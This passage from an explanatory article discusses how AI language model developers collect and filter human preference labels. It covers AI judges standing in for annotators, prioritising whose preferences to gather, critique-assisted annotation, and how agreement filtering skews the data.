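| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Replacing all human labels with AI labels therefore reduced performance only slightly on summaries, but on Anthropic's comparisons it produced a model no better than the one the researchers started with. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer judges may do better. Xu and colleagues think targeted labels beat full human labelling because their method leaves out noisy pairs. That is plausible, but people may reasonably disagree about some of those pairs, and an AI judge wouldn't necessarily detect what was lost by leaving them out.

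### Deciding whose choices to collect

An AI model may predict some people's preferences better than others'. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, therefore consider whose preference is at stake as well as how doubtful the label is. They estimate the error in each AI label as

s = μ · (1 − p)² + (1 − μ) · p²

p is the labelling model's estimate of the probability that this person prefers the first response, and μ is the average of three other models' estimates. If p is 0.9 and μ is 0.3, the expected error is 0.57. If both are 0.6, it is 0.24. A confident label that is far from the other models' average therefore goes to a person before an uncertain label that matches it.

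In one of the settings they tested, the priority of a pair is roughly proportional to

s · w / (U + 0.5)⁶

where w is the importance the developer gives to this person, and U measures how well the labels represent her so far, with 1 as a perfect score. Someone with a U of 0.7 gets about 2.5 times the priority of someone with a U of 0.9, if everything else is equal. This prevents the method from spending the whole budget on people whose answers are cheap to improve.

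With true labels for 20 per cent of the comparisons, the trained model recovered 75 to 86 per cent of the accuracy lost by using AI labels alone. However, the test used invented profiles with synthetic preferences, not real people. The method also relies on AI models to find one another's mistakes. If all four models wrongly predict that a devout grandmother wants a traditional wedding toast, the estimated error will be small and nobody will collect her actual preference.

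### Extending human judgements with AI

Liu and colleagues used a modest number of human judgements to guide many more AI ones. Their annotators first checked a small set of comparisons. Several AI models then labelled more, using prompts that included similar pairs people had already judged. After each round, the researchers looked for pairs that the reward model got wrong and had the AI models label others like them. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. The researchers then processed the rest of a 40-million-pair collection without further human help and kept 26 million.

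In a test of one round, filtering the data with AI models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, and giving those AI models examples of human judgements added another 0.9. Human checking raised the score by 2.3 points. The largest finished reward model, with eight billion parameters, outscored every other open reward model on all seven benchmarks the researchers used.

This process also risks amplifying the annotators' shared preferences. The AI models learn from the annotators' choices, and one of the filters removes pairs that contradict a reward model trained only on those choices. If the annotators all like a brisk tone, the filter will tend to remove comparisons in which the gentler response was chosen.

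Liu and colleagues could check for a bias toward style because one benchmark includes hard pairs in which the worse answer has the more appealing style. Their largest reward model got 86.5 per cent of these pairs right, compared with 54.0 per cent for an earlier model with 70 billion parameters, so the process doesn't seem to have spread this bias. No benchmark with fixed answers can rule out a shared bias about tone or values, because the annotators' choice is the standard for those.

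AI models also have biases. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they started from. A developer who replaces annotators with a judge from the same family as the model being trained may therefore train that model to sound more like itself.

### AI help for annotators

AI can also assist annotators instead of replacing them. *DxHF* (2025) points out that annotators have to read and weigh a lot before giving one verdict. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques that people could consult while judging code. A critique can draw attention to an error that many annotators would miss, such as the drops of water.

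The full protocol in the Skywork study let annotators use AI assistants and search engines, but they had to make the final decision themselves. This protocol worked best of the three conditions, though the study doesn't separate the effect of AI assistants from that of search engines. An annotator who reads a critique before forming her own view may adopt the critique's view. If three annotators read the same critique, they will agree more often whether or not the critique is right. A company could test for this by giving some annotators a critique with a deliberate mistake.

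### When higher agreement makes the data worse

The easiest way to raise agreement is to ask a narrower question. If the company asks which explanation of the sky has fewer than 80 words, annotators will agree almost perfectly, but their answers won't show which explanation a child would understand. Rubrics that contain only easily checked criteria have the same effect.

Another way is to discard pairs that annotators disagree on. Suppose that in 6,000 of the company's 10,000 pairs, one response contains a clear error, and each annotator has a 95 per cent chance of choosing the better response. In the other 4,000, the responses differ only in tone, and 60 per cent of people prefer one while 40 per cent prefer the other. Two annotators will agree on about 75 per cent of all the pairs.

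Now the company keeps only the pairs on which all three annotators agree. This leaves about 5,145 of the error pairs but only 1,120 of the tone pairs. Agreement in the remaining data is 100 per cent, although the annotators have not judged any pair more carefully. Tone pairs fall from 40 per cent of the data to 18 per cent. They also overstate the preference for the more popular response, which wins 77 per cent of them although only 60 per cent of people prefer it.

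As with majority labels, the filter suits accuracy better than tone. For the tone pairs, it removes the opinions the company was paying for.

Like Jin and colleagues, Malik and colleagues removed contested cases from their benchmark. They dropped around 30 per cent of their factual items because two AI judges disagreed about them, and left out safety categories such as subjective questions, unclear requests and requests that treat the model as human. Developers who use such benchmarks to choose training methods can't see from the results when a method handles contested cases badly.

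Ma and colleagues built a test for some of the individual preferences that go missing. Both responses to each prompt are generally good, but only one meets a particular user's criteria. The best reward model chose correctly for at most 75.94 per cent of pairs in any subject area. This is unsurprising, because the researchers hadn't told it anything about the user. It beat chance partly because the rejected responses were somewhat worse in general, with average helpfulness scores of 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the preferred ones. It would probably have done worse on pairs that differed only in how well they met the user's criteria.

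To find out whether its procedures have improved the data, the company needs a measure other than agreement between annotators. It could ask ten-year-olds to read the winning and losing explanations and then say in their own words why the sky is blue. If a new guideline raises agreement from 70 to 85 per cent but children learn no more from the winning explanations than before, the annotators have only learned to apply the guideline.

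### Human comparisons beside other rewards

For many tasks, developers no longer need people to compare answers, because a program can check a mathematical result or run code against tests. Developers can also produce comparisons automatically. In Lambert's example, a model writes one poem about a goldfish with the instruction to start each sentence with "g", and another without it. The first poem is then marked as the better answer to the prompt that includes the instruction. Liu and colleagues argue that simple rules like these often can't capture complex preferences, so they still train reward models.

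Several companies described a similar division of labour in 2025. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 lists automatic rules, a model that marks responses against a reference answer, and, for requests without a reference answer, a reward model trained on human preference data. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes automatic checks combined with a procedure in which the model compares pairs of its own responses. People helped to write the rubrics for these comparisons, so they influence the standard but don't choose between the responses.

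DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model describes automatic rules for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models "to capture human preferences" for general requests. A fuller version, published in *Nature* that September, explains that DeepSeek used another of its models to choose the preferred responses in the helpfulness comparisons.

The balance in the newest models is unknown, according to Lambert. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data and their methods for collecting it. Many new teams skip human comparisons because of the cost and use AI feedback or existing reward models instead. Much of the other human work that developers now pay for is writing prompts and solving tasks that are still hard for the best models.
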